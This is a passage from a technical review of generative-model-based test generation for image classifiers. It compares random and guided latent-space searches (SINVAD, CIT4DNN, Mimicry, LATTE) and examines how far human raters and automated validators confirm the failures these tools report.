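The drawback is that the representation takes work to build. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this requires considerable expertise in the subject and is especially difficult for high-dimensional inputs. Curves suit digits because a digit consists of a few strokes, but nobody has an equally simple description of a dog in a garden. Zohdinasab and colleagues accept that VAEs and GANs are very useful for photographs like those in ImageNet, but add that a good generator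 needs a representative training set, which may be hard to obtain.

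## Is random sampling enough inside the learned space?

Speth and colleagues tested four classifiers with random latent draws and with a guided search, using the same kind of generator for both. Their guided test begins as a random draw and then makes it harder to classify:

1. The program picks a class and draws a latent vector z, with each coordinate uniform between −1 and 1. It sets an offset δ to zero.
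2. The decoder turns z + δ into an image of the requested class, and the classifier reads it.
3. Backpropagation through the classifier and the decoder gives the slope of the loss along each latent coordinate. The loss is high when the classifier gives the requested class a low score.
4. The program moves every coordinate of δ by 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss, but never lets it go beyond 0.5 either way.
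5. After 20 rounds of steps 2 to 4, the program decodes z + δ once more and records the classifier's answer.

A random test decodes z and immediately records the classifier's prediction. In both cases, the oracle counts a failure when the prediction differs from the class requested from the generator.

| Classifier | Random tests that fail | Guided tests that fail | Ratio | Ratio per classifier run |
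|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.21% | 14.73% | 70 | 3.3 |
| Digits, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.86% | 75 | 3.6 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | 7.78% | 75.87% | 9.8 | 0.46 |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.74% | 44.17% | 25 | 1.2 |

The last column is calculated from the published rates and does not appear in the paper. A guided test runs the classifier 21 times (20 in the loop and once at the end), whereas a random test runs it once. If both methods get the same number of runs, guided testing finds about 3.5 times as many failures as random testing on digits, down from over 70 times, and random testing finds about twice as many as guided testing on the first traffic-sign network.

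That reversal was bound to happen because a guided test takes 21 runs to reveal at most one failure, so it cannot beat random sampling if more than 1 random draw in 21, or 4.8%, fails. In general, a search that takes c runs and succeeds with probability q beats random sampling only if q/c is greater than the random failure rate θ. Guidance is therefore most useful for accurate classifiers, which fail on few random draws.

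Counting only classifier runs understates the computation in the guided search, because 20 of its 21 runs also need a backward pass. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward one, a guided test takes as long as 41 forward passes. The guided search's advantage on digits is then less than twofold, and random draws find more failures for the same computation on both traffic-sign networks. On the first of these networks, a guided search stopped after 10 rounds would still find only about 6 failures per 100 classifier runs, compared with 8 for random draws, even before counting the backward passes.

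The comparison changes if a person has to judge every image. On the first digit network, they would have to look at about 476 random images to find one failure, but only 7 guided ones. If the tester trusts the requested class as the label, a person only has to check the apparent failures, and guidance saves no human work per failure.

Speth and colleagues generated 86,000 guided traffic-sign tests in about seven minutes, or 5 milliseconds each. When failures can be found this quickly, a tester soon has thousands of them and needs to know how many different problems they represent.

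### Searching without gradients

SINVAD, the method developed by Kang and colleagues, searches latent space without gradients. It uses two algorithms for different purposes.

The simpler method is hill climbing, which looks for an image with a chosen score. It starts from a random vector or an encoded test image and works through the 400 latent coordinates one at a time. For each coordinate, it adds a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, decodes the new vector and scores the image. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the old value.

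Kang and colleagues ran the same algorithm on pixels, changing only the function that turns the list of numbers into an image. The pixel search produced static from a random start, while the latent search produced something like a digit. Even when it started from a real test digit, the pixel search produced a digit covered in noise. A standard normal step can turn a black pixel white, and the score does not penalise the resulting speck.

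For images on which the classifier changes its answer, SINVAD uses a genetic algorithm. Let x₀ be the seed image and E the encoder. The fitness of a candidate image x, which the algorithm tries to make as small as possible, is

- infinite, if the classifier gives x the same class as x₀
- the distance |E(x) − E(x₀)|, if it gives x a different class.

The algorithm fills its first population by adding random vectors to the seed's latent vector. In each generation, it decodes and scores all the candidates and keeps the ten best. It produces new candidates by joining part of one survivor to part of another, adding noise to some coordinates and resetting others to the seed's values. A candidate counts as a failure if the classifier gives it a different class from the seed's.

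An infinite score gives the search no direction, so it must find its first change of class by chance. The random vectors in the first population make this fairly likely. Each has 400 standard normal entries and so a length of about 20, the same as a typical draw from the prior. The first generation is therefore close to a random-latent test, and most of the search moves the successful candidates back towards the seed.

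The resulting images lie close to the decision boundary. For 10,000 such MNIST images, the average gap between the classifier's two highest scores was 0.064, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test images. On ImageNet-32, the gaps were 0.042 and 0.195. SINVAD thus achieves its search objective, but Kang and colleagues did not compare it with random latent draws, so these results do not show that it finds failures faster.

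Kang and colleagues also used the search to measure which classes a network confuses. In 1,000 attempts for each pair of digits, the algorithm tried to change an image of one digit until the classifier classified it as the other. It succeeded fewer than 200 times between 0 and 1 in either direction, but more than 900 times between 4 and 9. When they deliberately mixed up some of the training labels for a pair of digits, the success rate for that pair rose. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, the success rate tracked the amount of mixing more closely (a correlation of 0.877) than the error rate on the test set did (0.525).

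### Why latent space is still too large to cover

Random latent vectors nearly all have similar lengths. The squares of k standard normal coordinates add up to k on average, so the vector's length is usually close to √k, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large k is. With 16 coordinates, most random vectors have a length between 3 and 5, so random testing practically never produces images from much shorter or longer ones.

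Even within the usual range of lengths, there are too many combinations of coordinate values to try. Suppose a tester divides each of 16 coordinates into 5 equally probable intervals. Choosing one interval for each coordinate gives 5¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹¹, combinations. At a thousand images a second, testing one image from each combination would take nearly five years for a single class.

Combinatorial testing, a method from conventional software testing, covers every combination of values for each pair or triple of inputs, but not for all inputs together. The 16 coordinates form 120 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of intervals, for a total of 3,000. One image covers 120 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all. For triples, the total is 70,000, and each image covers 560.

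Combinatorial testing is useful if a failure depends on only a few coordinates. For example, a classifier might misread any digit for which one coordinate is in its lowest fifth and another is in its highest. But random draws also find such failures quickly, since each draw meets both conditions with probability 1/25. If a failure needs all 16 coordinates to be in particular intervals, random draws will practically never find it, and a set of tests that covers every pair isn't guaranteed to find it either. Combinatorial testing makes its coverage goal achievable by giving up the guarantee of finding such failures.

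### Covering combinations with CIT4DNN

In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) applied this method to latent space with a tool called CIT4DNN. They divided each of their MNIST generator's nine latent coordinates into 20 intervals of equal probability. The tool builds a covering array, a table in which each row assigns an interval to every coordinate, and every combination of intervals for any three coordinates appears in at least one row. It then picks a vector from each row's intervals and decodes it into an image.

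Any three coordinates have 20³, or 8,000, combinations of intervals, so a table that covers them all needs at least 8,000 rows. CIT4DNN needed about 14,600 rows, and random sampling needed about 100,000 images to reach the same coverage. A gap of this size is expected from probability theory. The nine coordinates have 672,000 three-way combinations, and a random image has a 1 in 8,000 chance of covering any particular one, so covering them all should take about 8,000 × ln(672,000), or 107,000, random images. The covering array avoids the last stage of random sampling, when nearly every new image repeats combinations that earlier images have already covered.

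The array needed about a seventh as many images as random sampling, and the time fell from 137 seconds to 15. But Dola and colleagues did not report how many failures the random images revealed. CIT4DNN doesn't use the classifier's answers to choose its tests, so it can't direct them toward failures. If failures are no more common in the combinations that random sampling takes longest to cover than elsewhere, the array will find few more failures per image than random sampling does.

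The larger claimed advantage is for rare inputs. Dola and colleagues defined an input as rare if its latent vector was unusually short or long. In their most extreme setting, the permitted lengths account for about 1 in 10,000 draws from the prior. In an hour, the random baseline drew 1.5 billion vectors for MNIST, but only 158,000 had a permitted length, and these covered 88% of the three-way combinations. CIT4DNN covered all of them with 16,100 images in 74 seconds. It excludes rows that cannot produce a permitted length. When a vector drawn from one of the remaining rows does not have a permitted length, a constraint solver finds one in the same intervals that does.

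Random sampling did badly here mainly because the baseline discarded nearly all of its 1.5 billion draws, most of which were unnecessary. A standard normal distribution is equally dense in every direction, so a tester can give every random vector a suitable length by dividing it by its own length and multiplying it by a length drawn from the rare range. Generating the same 158,000 vectors this way would have taken minutes instead of an hour, although CIT4DNN would still have needed only a tenth as many.

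The choice of length affected how often tests failed. A test failed when two networks trained for the same task disagreed. For tasks with a numerical answer, Dola and colleagues counted a disagreement when the two answers had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range. The rates below are their number of disagreements divided by their number of tests.

| Images | Disagreement at common lengths | Disagreement at rare lengths |
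|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Aircraft runways (TaxiNet) | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated driving (Udacity) | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The rise for digits is large and consistent with the earlier finding that wider random draws produce more failures, but it is less clear that classifier errors explain it. The two digit networks got 0.95% and 1.47% of the real test images wrong, so they disagreed on at most 2.4% of them. They disagreed on 5.2% of the digits generated from vectors of common length, more than twice that rate. Either the generated digits are harder than real ones or some of them are unclear, and vectors of unusual length may well produce more unclear images.

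Dola and colleagues also compared their tool, CIT4DNN, with the version of SINVAD that searches for disagreement between two networks, using a different pair of digit networks. SINVAD found 842 disagreements in five hours. CIT4DNN found 671 with one set of tests and 1,339 with two sets, which took 50 seconds to generate. It makes the additional set with little computation by shuffling the columns of the array, so that the intervals apply to different coordinates.

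### Searching for the boundary between two classes

A search can also use the classifier's second choice to pick a direction. If a network shown a 5 gives its second-highest score to 6, mixing in features of a 6 is more likely to change its answer than moving at random. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool built around this idea.

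Mimicry uses a StyleGAN, the kind of generator introduced earlier, whose intermediate vector w has separate parts for different layers. The parts for the early layers mostly control overall shape, those for the middle layers control texture and finer structure, and the last few mainly affect colour. The tool draws a starting image and notes the classifier's second choice. It then generates an image of that rival class and mixes the two vectors layer by layer:

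w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g,

where w₀ belongs to the starting image, w_g to the rival image, and κ has a separate weight for each layer. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ is the score of the original class and p₂ that of its closest rival. The value is 0 when the two scores are equal. A further objective rewards unusual combinations of weights, so that the search does not settle on one mixture too early.

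Mimicry aims for an image on the boundary between two classes, and the result may fall on either side. If the classifier already gets a starting image wrong, Mimicry discards it and draws another. It therefore has no failure oracle in the usual sense, and it mainly measures success by how evenly the classifier divides its scores between the two classes.

By this measure, Mimicry came closer to the boundary than SINVAD on all five image collections tested, although the difference was not statistically significant on MNIST. Mimicry also better controlled which boundary it approached. On CIFAR-10, the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two choices for 30% of SINVAD's final images, but this never happened with Mimicry. On ten ImageNet classes, it happened for 59% of SINVAD's final images and 7% of Mimicry's. SINVAD did poorly on these photographs partly because of its stopping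 rule. It shrinks its random changes when it makes no progress, and on complex images they soon became so small that the search ended early.

Mimicry's precision takes a lot of computation. Weißl and colleagues allowed up to 15,000 classifier runs for each boundary image, which took about 79 seconds for a digit and nearly seven minutes for an ImageNet photograph. At the random failure rate of 0.21% that Speth and colleagues measured on one digit network, 15,000 random draws would produce about 32 failures. The comparison is rough because the generators and classifiers were different, but it shows that a tester who only wants failures should not use that many runs on a single boundary image. Mimicry makes more sense for examining the boundary between two particular classes.

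Merabishvili and colleagues tried a much simpler way to reach a boundary with the same kind of generator. Their "first-flip" method starts from a random image that the model classifies correctly and applies truncation in small steps, pulling the intermediate vector towards the average. It uses the classifier's output only to decide when to stop, which it does as soon as the prediction changes. They compared this with a version of Mimicry's mixing that uses binary search to find the smallest amount of a rival class that changes the prediction. One variant of the mixing method, called adaptive, increased truncation only until a starting image became usable.

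The oracle counted a test as a failure when the class changed from the starting class, and human reviewers then checked the images. The figures below give, for each setting, the share of random starting vectors that led to an image the reviewers accepted.

| Images | Mixing, no truncation | Mixing, best fixed truncation | Mixing, adaptive truncation | First-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.2% | 4.4% | 9.3% | 3.8% |
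| Fashion-MNIST | 5.3% | 6.1% | 13.0% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 13.5% | 5.1% | 6.0% |

According to the paper's summary, mixing detects more failures than truncation alone, but on Fashion-MNIST truncation alone did about twice as well as the best mixing method. Adaptive truncation helped on two of the datasets and made little difference on the third. The reviewers judged only about 25 images for each setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The rates are also per starting vector, not per classifier run, and a binary search may use more runs per vector than a short series of truncation steps.

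Searches that generate thousands of images become impractical with slow generators. At the 961 milliseconds per digit that Maryam and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion, Mimicry's budget of 15,000 images would take four hours for each result. HyNeA, the diffusion-based tool that Weissl, Riccio and colleagues presented in 2026, instead uses a hypernetwork to steer the diffusion model towards images that cause failures. A hypernetwork is an additional network whose output modifies another network.

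### A random test that beats guided searches

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents LATTE, which uses no feedback and found more failures than SINVAD and Mimicry. LATTE encodes a seed image and a randomly chosen image from another class, called an anchor. It divides the straight line between their latent vectors into ten steps and moves a fixed number of steps from the seed towards the anchor. The generator is a vector-quantised VAE, which has a fixed list of latent codes learned in training. LATTE replaces the new vector with the nearest codes on the list and decodes them. It makes one image for each pair of seed and anchor.

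In the single-classifier experiments, LATTE started from 100 seeds that the classifier had classified correctly. The oracle flagged any image whose predicted class differed from its seed's.

| Classifier | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |

On LeNet-4, SINVAD changed the classifier's answer for 32% of the seeds, Mimicry for 99% and LATTE for all of them. LATTE was also the fastest because it can decode a large batch of images at once, whereas the other tools need the classifier's response to each image to choose the next one.

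LATTE is a form of random testing by the definition used here. It chooses seeds that the classifier gets right, but otherwise it draws images from a fixed distribution and ignores the results of earlier tests. This distribution is much better suited to testing than the prior because it concentrates on images between two classes. LATTE's success suggests that a tester can gain as much from choosing where to sample as from searching.

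However, the failure counts exaggerate how many mistakes LATTE finds. In the main experiments, a generated image could be up to halfway between a seed and an anchor from another class, so its correct label may have changed too. If it did, a classifier that changes its prediction has made no mistake. The paper acknowledges this and describes a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not a definite error. It also compares features of each generated image with those of its seed, and LATTE's images stayed closer to their seeds than the other tools' images did. That makes the comparison between tools fairer, but a small average difference does not prove that any particular image kept its label.

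The failure rate is uncertain because the paper describes the number of test images as both 10,000 per seed and 10,000 in total. The 2,982 failures on LeNet-4 would be about 30% of the tests if the total was 10,000, but 0.3% if it was a million. The main comparison does not include random draws from the prior as a baseline, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the anchors.

A second set of experiments used disagreement between two networks as the oracle, with 10,000 images for each tool. On MNIST, SINVAD produced 264 disagreements, CIT4DNN 718 and LATTE 2,756. With this oracle, a change in an image's label does not count as a classifier error if both networks recognise the change. But two good networks can also disagree about an ambiguous image, and images between two classes are especially likely to be ambiguous.

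### Do guided searches keep finding the same failures?

A high failure count may include many repeats. Speth and colleagues ran their guided search 200 times for each of 43 traffic-sign classes, always starting from the zero vector. They reported failures in 65.12% of the tests, or 5,600 of 8,600. The search has no randomness after its starting point, so all 200 tests for a class should produce the same image. The published rate fits this exactly, since 65.12% is 28 out of 43. The 5,600 failures were therefore probably 28 different images, each counted 200 times.

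In normal use, Speth and colleagues start each search from a new random vector and let each coordinate move by at most 0.5. The random starts spread out the tests, and the limit keeps each search for a failure near its start. This combines some of the coverage of random sampling with the higher success rate of guided search, although neighbouring starts may still lead to the same failure region.

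Searches that evolve one population of tests carry a greater risk of clustering. Pareto optimisation pursues several goals at once, such as making a test both close to its seed and badly misclassified. It favours tests that no other test beats on every goal, so the search moves away from inputs that score worse, even though many of them may also fail. In *Can search-based testing with Pareto optimization effectively cover failure-revealing test inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) tried two such algorithms on an automated parking system and a classifier of handwritten digits. Neither covered the failing inputs better than a simple random search.

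This result concerns coverage, so a guided search could still find more failures in total. If a classifier fails on both very thin and very slanted digits, a search might return a thousand thin ones and no slanted ones. Retraining on those images could fix the failures on thin digits but not those on slanted ones.

LATTE's comparison with two networks recorded which two classes the networks named each time they disagreed. SINVAD's disagreements were concentrated in a few pairs of classes, while LATTE's covered more pairs, even with the same number of failures from each tool. This is some evidence that LATTE finds more varied failures, but the number of pairs is only a rough measure of how many separate problems a tool has found, because many failures for one pair could have a single cause.

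Speth and colleagues checked this more directly by planting a known fault. They gave wrong labels to training images with bright borders, trained a classifier on the result and ran 2,000 tests for one traffic sign. In the most heavily affected classifier, random latent draws revealed the fault without any search. About 1,000 of the random images had bright borders, and the classifier gave the correct class a score below 20% on about 500 of the 2,000. Guided search raised the share of images with bright borders from roughly 50% to 60%, or about 1,200 images.

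The difficult images were grouped by their latent vectors to identify the fault. In a classifier with fewer wrong labels, one group contained 385 images, and the vector at its centre decoded into a sign with a bright border. None of the three groups found in the original classifier was nearly as close to the average vector for bright-bordered signs. Grouping needs many failures but does not depend on how the tester found them, and random draws could have supplied enough for a fault this common. A fault that affected 1 image in 100,000 would be a much better reason to use a guided search, provided the search looked in more than one place.

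## Are the failures found there real, and which ones are missed?

When a tester uses a generator to produce a 4 and the classifier classifies the image as a 9, the image may show a 4 (valid, with the expected label), a 9 (valid, but with a changed label) or no digit (invalid). An oracle that only compares the classifier's output with the requested class reports a failure in all three cases, but only the first is clearly the classifier's mistake.

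The better the classifier, the more of its reported failures are false alarms. Let g be the probability that the generator does not show the requested class, and c the probability that the classifier misreads an image that does show it. If the classifier always gives some other answer when the generator goes wrong, the share of reported failures that are real is

(1 − g)c / (g + (1 − g)c).

Suppose the generator produces one bad image in every 1,000. If the classifier misclassifies 1% of good images, 91% of the reported failures are real. If it misclassifies 0.1%, half are real, and if it misclassifies 0.01%, only 9% are.

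That calculation is for random latent draws, and a guided search can do worse. The search looks for images that lower the score of the expected class, either by exposing a weakness in the classifier or by turning the 4 into a 9. Riccio and Tonella cite their own earlier experiment, in which failing images were more likely to be invalid when the tool searched on a good classifier than on a poor one.

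### How many reported failures do people confirm?

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators until each had produced 100 failing images of a 5 for MNIST, 100 for the SVHN house numbers and 20 failing images of a pizza for ImageNet. They left DeepJanus out of the pizza task because it works by bending curves, and no suitable curve model of a photograph was available. Two online workers then judged each image, with 220 workers taking part in all. They could label a digit image as any of the ten classes or as not a digit, and a pizza image as pizza, the classifier's answer, some other object or no real object.

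The published percentages leave out images on which the two workers disagreed about validity. Multiplying the shares for agreement, validity and label preservation gives the share of reported failures that people confirmed. The results below are upper estimates, because two workers who both accepted an image may still have named different digits.

| Tool | What it changes | Digits, of 100 | House numbers, of 100 | Pizza, of 20 |
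|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 69 | 41 | 17 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 98 | 35 | 19 |
| SINVAD | Latent vector | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generator | 50 | 28 | 20 |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 89 | 4 | not run |

SINVAD's house numbers show why validity and label preservation need separate checks. Both workers accepted 67 of the 100 images as house numbers, but only about 6 of those were still 5s. The generator had produced plausible house numbers, but the search had changed the digit in most of them.

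On the pizza task, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations used the same kind of pretrained generator, yet people confirmed 5 of SINVAD's failures and all 20 of Feature Perturbations'. Riccio and Tonella suggest that this is because Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training, while SINVAD's latent values can fall outside it. This explanation is plausible, but the tools also differ in which layer they alter and how they search.

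The low figure for DLFuzz on house numbers is odd, since its noise is usually too faint to turn a 5 into another digit. SVHN images are small and blurred, and some include part of a neighbouring digit, so workers may have struggled with the original photographs too. The comparison can't test this because it includes no unaltered house numbers. It also covers only one class per task, and a 5 may be easier or harder than other digits to turn into a different digit.

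### Does a more advanced generator help?

Those tools differ in their generators and their search methods. Maryam and colleagues kept the search method fixed and ran it with a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion. The search evolves 25 latent vectors for up to 250 rounds, keeps every latent value within the range observed for that generator, and stops at the first misclassified image. Each generator supplied 100 starting images for each of five tasks, and the search used only those that the classifier labelled correctly. Two of the 364 assessors judged each failing image.

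The table gives the results for the larger of two step sizes. An image counts as valid only if both assessors accepted it, so disputed images count as invalid, unlike in Riccio and Tonella's percentages.

| Task | Generator | Reported failures | Valid | Valid with expected label | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
| | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
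| | Stable Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | VAE | 66 | 26 | 8 | 12% |
| | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| | Stable Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| | Stable Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bear (ImageNet) | VAE | 14 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
| | Stable Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
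| Pizza (ImageNet) | VAE | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| | Stable Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

The searches reported 1,104 failures in total, and people confirmed 363 (33%). Another 324 were valid images that had lost their expected label, and the remaining 417 were invalid or disputed. Failure counts that nobody has checked by eye could therefore shrink by two-thirds, and if they shrank unevenly, the ranking of the tools could change. On MNIST, Stable Diffusion produced nearly as many reported failures as the GAN, but people confirmed only 12 of its images, compared with 42 of the GAN's.

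Stable Diffusion did much better on CIFAR-10 and found the most confirmed failures on both ImageNet tasks. The paper gives its CIFAR-10 advantage over the GAN as up to 32 times, but 32 is the difference between the two counts, 37 and 5, and the ratio is about seven. The VAE's high percentages on ImageNet are based on very few images, because most of its starting pictures were too poor for the classifier to recognise.

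Naming a class in the text prompt does not guarantee that the generated image will show it. Stable Diffusion was prompted for a teddy bear, but 36 of its 82 valid images for that task did not preserve the label.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation. Across all tasks, people confirmed 271 of the 715 failures found with smaller steps, or 38%. Larger steps had a slightly lower confirmation rate but yielded more confirmed failures. They did much worse in at least one case, Stable Diffusion on house numbers, where people confirmed 15 of 66 failures with small steps and 4 of 95 with large ones.

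Weißl and colleagues also had human assessors judge images from Mimicry, the tool that mixes features of two classes. They report that the assessors found Mimicry's images valid more often than those from SINVAD and DeepJanus, and that Mimicry preserved labels more often. They describe the other two tools' images as mainly corrupted or invalid. That description fits complex photographs better than simple digits, since Riccio and Tonella's workers accepted 96 of the 100 MNIST images from each of those two tools.

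Mimicry's label preservation has to be interpreted with care, because the tool looks for images to which the classifier gives two nearly equal scores, however far they are from the starting image. If people plainly see a 5 where the classifier is split between 5 and 6, the decision boundary is in the wrong place, but if people are split too, the boundary may be correct.

### Can a program do the checking?

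Human judgement is the slowest part of these studies, so researchers have tried to automate it. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, use a VAE as a validator, a program that accepts or rejects test images. They train the VAE on the classifier's training images. Its decoder returns a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel instead of a single value, and the validator uses these to calculate the test image's probability. It rejects images whose probability falls below a cut-off.

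The cut-off for digits was the value that best separated real MNIST digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing when both were run through the VAE. With this cut-off, the validator wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits and wrongly accepted 1.42% of the clothing. For house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the invalid images, the corresponding error rates were 2.4% and 6.19%. Telling a shoe from a digit is much easier than telling a damaged digit from a legible one, so these rates may not hold for damaged digits.

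Riccio and Tonella compared this validator, DAIV, with SelfOracle, which also uses a VAE but needs no invalid images. SelfOracle measures how badly the VAE reconstructs each training image, fits a statistical distribution to these errors, and rejects any image whose error would be very unusual. Riccio and Tonella set the cut-off so that it should reject only 1 in 10,000 ordinary images.

On average, the two validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. A program that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often, about 88% of the time when averaged in the same way, because people accepted most of the images.

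The validators SelfOracle and DAIV caught very few invalid images. Across all tests except DeepJanus's house numbers, SelfOracle accepted all 65 images that both workers called invalid, and DAIV accepted 55. Both validators rejected practically all of DeepJanus's house numbers, including 46 that people could read.

DAIV did worst on DeepXplore's digits. The workers agreed on 93 of them, accepting 75 and rejecting 18. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 good images and accepted all 18 bad ones. One of DeepXplore's changes had turned some images almost completely white or black, and a VAE can probably reconstruct a nearly blank image with little error. The readable digits often had backgrounds that were not fully black. MNIST contains no such backgrounds, so the VAE reconstructed them poorly.

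These programs make mistakes because they measure how closely an image resembles the training data, whereas validity depends on whether a person can name what it shows. They also accept images that people reject. For example, the validators accepted all 20 of SINVAD's pizza images, but the two workers agreed on only ten of them and rejected four of those. Riccio and Tonella describe the rejected images as patches of unrelated elements, each built from details that the VAE had learned to reconstruct.

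Changing the model inside the validator can completely change which images it rejects. Dola and colleagues repeated their test with PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the probability of an image one pixel at a time. It separated digits from clothing slightly better than the VAE, but it rejected all of DLFuzz's failing digits for four MNIST networks. The VAE had rejected 36% to 46% of the digits for three of the networks and under 1% for the fourth. In Riccio and Tonella's later study, people accepted all 99 DLFuzz digits on which they agreed.

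A bad validator can also reject real failures. DAIV rejected 59 of those 99 digits, nearly all of which still showed a 5 that the classifier had mislabeled.

Dola and colleagues put the validator inside the DeepXplore search, so that the search favoured images to which the VAE assigned high probability. They report 5.6 times as many valid digits as before and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers, and the average time to find a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same validator was used to guide the search and to decide which results were valid. The experiment therefore shows that the search can find images the validator accepts, but people would have to look at the images to establish how many are readable.

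Invalid images can also make a set of tests look more thorough than it is. Dola and colleagues measured four kinds of neuron coverage, all based on how strongly a test activates the network's units. In 72% of their comparisons, the invalid images covered at least as much as the valid ones. A tool that rewards coverage can therefore score highly with unrecognizable images.

### If an image confuses people too, has the classifier failed?

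Kang and colleagues checked SINVAD's images by measuring how confusing people found them, rather than asking people how realistic the images were.

They started from 100 test images in each of two collections, MNIST digits and EMNIST letters. For each seed, SINVAD produced an image near the classifier's decision boundary, for example between 7 and 9. Two standard adversarial methods, FGSM and C&W, then changed the pixels of the same seed to reach the same boundary. About 300 participants for each collection rated how much an image resembled each of the two classes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score was

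5 − |target rating − source rating|,

where the source is the seed's class and the target is the other one. A clear 7 rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" scores 1. An image rated 3 for both scores 5.

When people compared a seed image with three images made from it, SINVAD's image was the most confusing in 55% of comparisons for digits and 58% for letters. FGSM was the next most confusing method, and the difference between the two was statistically significant but modest. The reported effect sizes were 0.259 for digits and 0.297 for letters, which means that a randomly chosen SINVAD image would be more confusing than a randomly chosen FGSM image about 63% of the time for digits and 65% for letters, if ties are split evenly. People also took a little longer over SINVAD's digits, averaging 7.20 seconds, compared with 6.90 for FGSM's and 6.13 for real images.

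Kang and colleagues take human confusion about these digits as evidence that the search stayed among realistic images. A search in pixel space can fool a classifier with noise that leaves a 7 looking like a 7. But they argue that if a search can produce only realistic digits, and the classifier handles ordinary digits well, the search has to make a digit that looks like something between a 7 and a 9 to fool it.

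The same result also casts doubt on whether the failures are real. If people cannot decide whether an image shows a 7 or a 9, it has no single right answer, and a classifier that picks either one has not clearly made a mistake. The image also does not meet Riccio and Tonella's definition of a valid input, which requires a person to label it with confidence.

The study's check for meaningless images does not rule this out. Kang and colleagues added the two ratings for each image and found that SINVAD's digits averaged 6.12, close to the 6.24 for real ones. But a clear digit rated 5 and 1 has the same total as an ambiguous one rated 3 and 3. The check would detect a scribble rated 1 and 1, but it can't distinguish a clear digit from a borderline one.

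Two other findings support the view that these images are borderline. SINVAD's images were less strongly tied to the class of their seed than the other methods' images were, as one would expect of pictures midway between two digits. The classifier also gave two digits nearly equal scores on these boundary images, about which people were undecided too. Such scores are reasonable for an image that could be either digit.

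Riccio and Tonella's results complicate this reading, because both workers accepted 96 of SINVAD's 100 failing digits as valid, and 58% of the accepted ones kept their label. Some of the tool's failures are therefore real. But the workers could not answer "I can't tell", so they probably accepted some borderline digits as valid.

Many of SINVAD's images are probably both realistic and ambiguous. The human study is reasonable evidence that the search produces images that look like digits, but not that the classifier was wrong about them. If anything, a higher confusion score makes an image weaker evidence of a mistake.

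A better test would be to ask many people to name each digit, or say they don't know, and compare their answers with the classifier's scores. If 60% of people saw a 4 and 40% saw a 9, scores of 0.55 and 0.45 would be reasonable, while a score of 0.99 for either digit would show overconfidence. Borderline images can therefore reveal overconfidence, but SINVAD's search favours images on which the classifier is already unsure.

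### What can a generator not show?

Checking the images a generator produces doesn't show which failures it missed. Kang and colleagues warn that SINVAD may be poorly suited to finding unfairness because, for example, a VAE trained on a face collection with few members of one ethnic group or gender will rarely generate such faces. They inferred this from how VAEs learn and did not measure it.

Suppose a group makes up 1 in 1,000 training images and the classifier fails on 20% of its members. If the generator produces the group at that frequency, a tester needs 5,000 random draws on average to find one of these failures. If it produces the group a tenth as often, the average rises to 50,000. A guided search of the generator's latent space may still reach images that the generator rarely produces, but not those it cannot produce.

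GANs are known to leave out some kinds of objects. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau and colleagues used a program to label the objects in real photographs and GAN images, then compared how often each object appeared. GANs trained on photographs of churches produced convincing buildings but tended to leave out people, cars and fences. A viewer would be unlikely to notice this from a single image, because a church with nobody in front of it looks normal.

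Diffusion models are newer and, according to Maryam and colleagues, less prone to this kind of collapse, but their settings can still reduce variety. In Stable Diffusion, raising the guidance scale makes images follow the text prompt more closely, so the requested class is more likely to appear but the images vary less. Maryam and colleagues set the scale to 3.5 for starting images and 1.4 during the search. They counted failures in their benchmark but did not measure which kinds of teddy bear or pizza never appeared.

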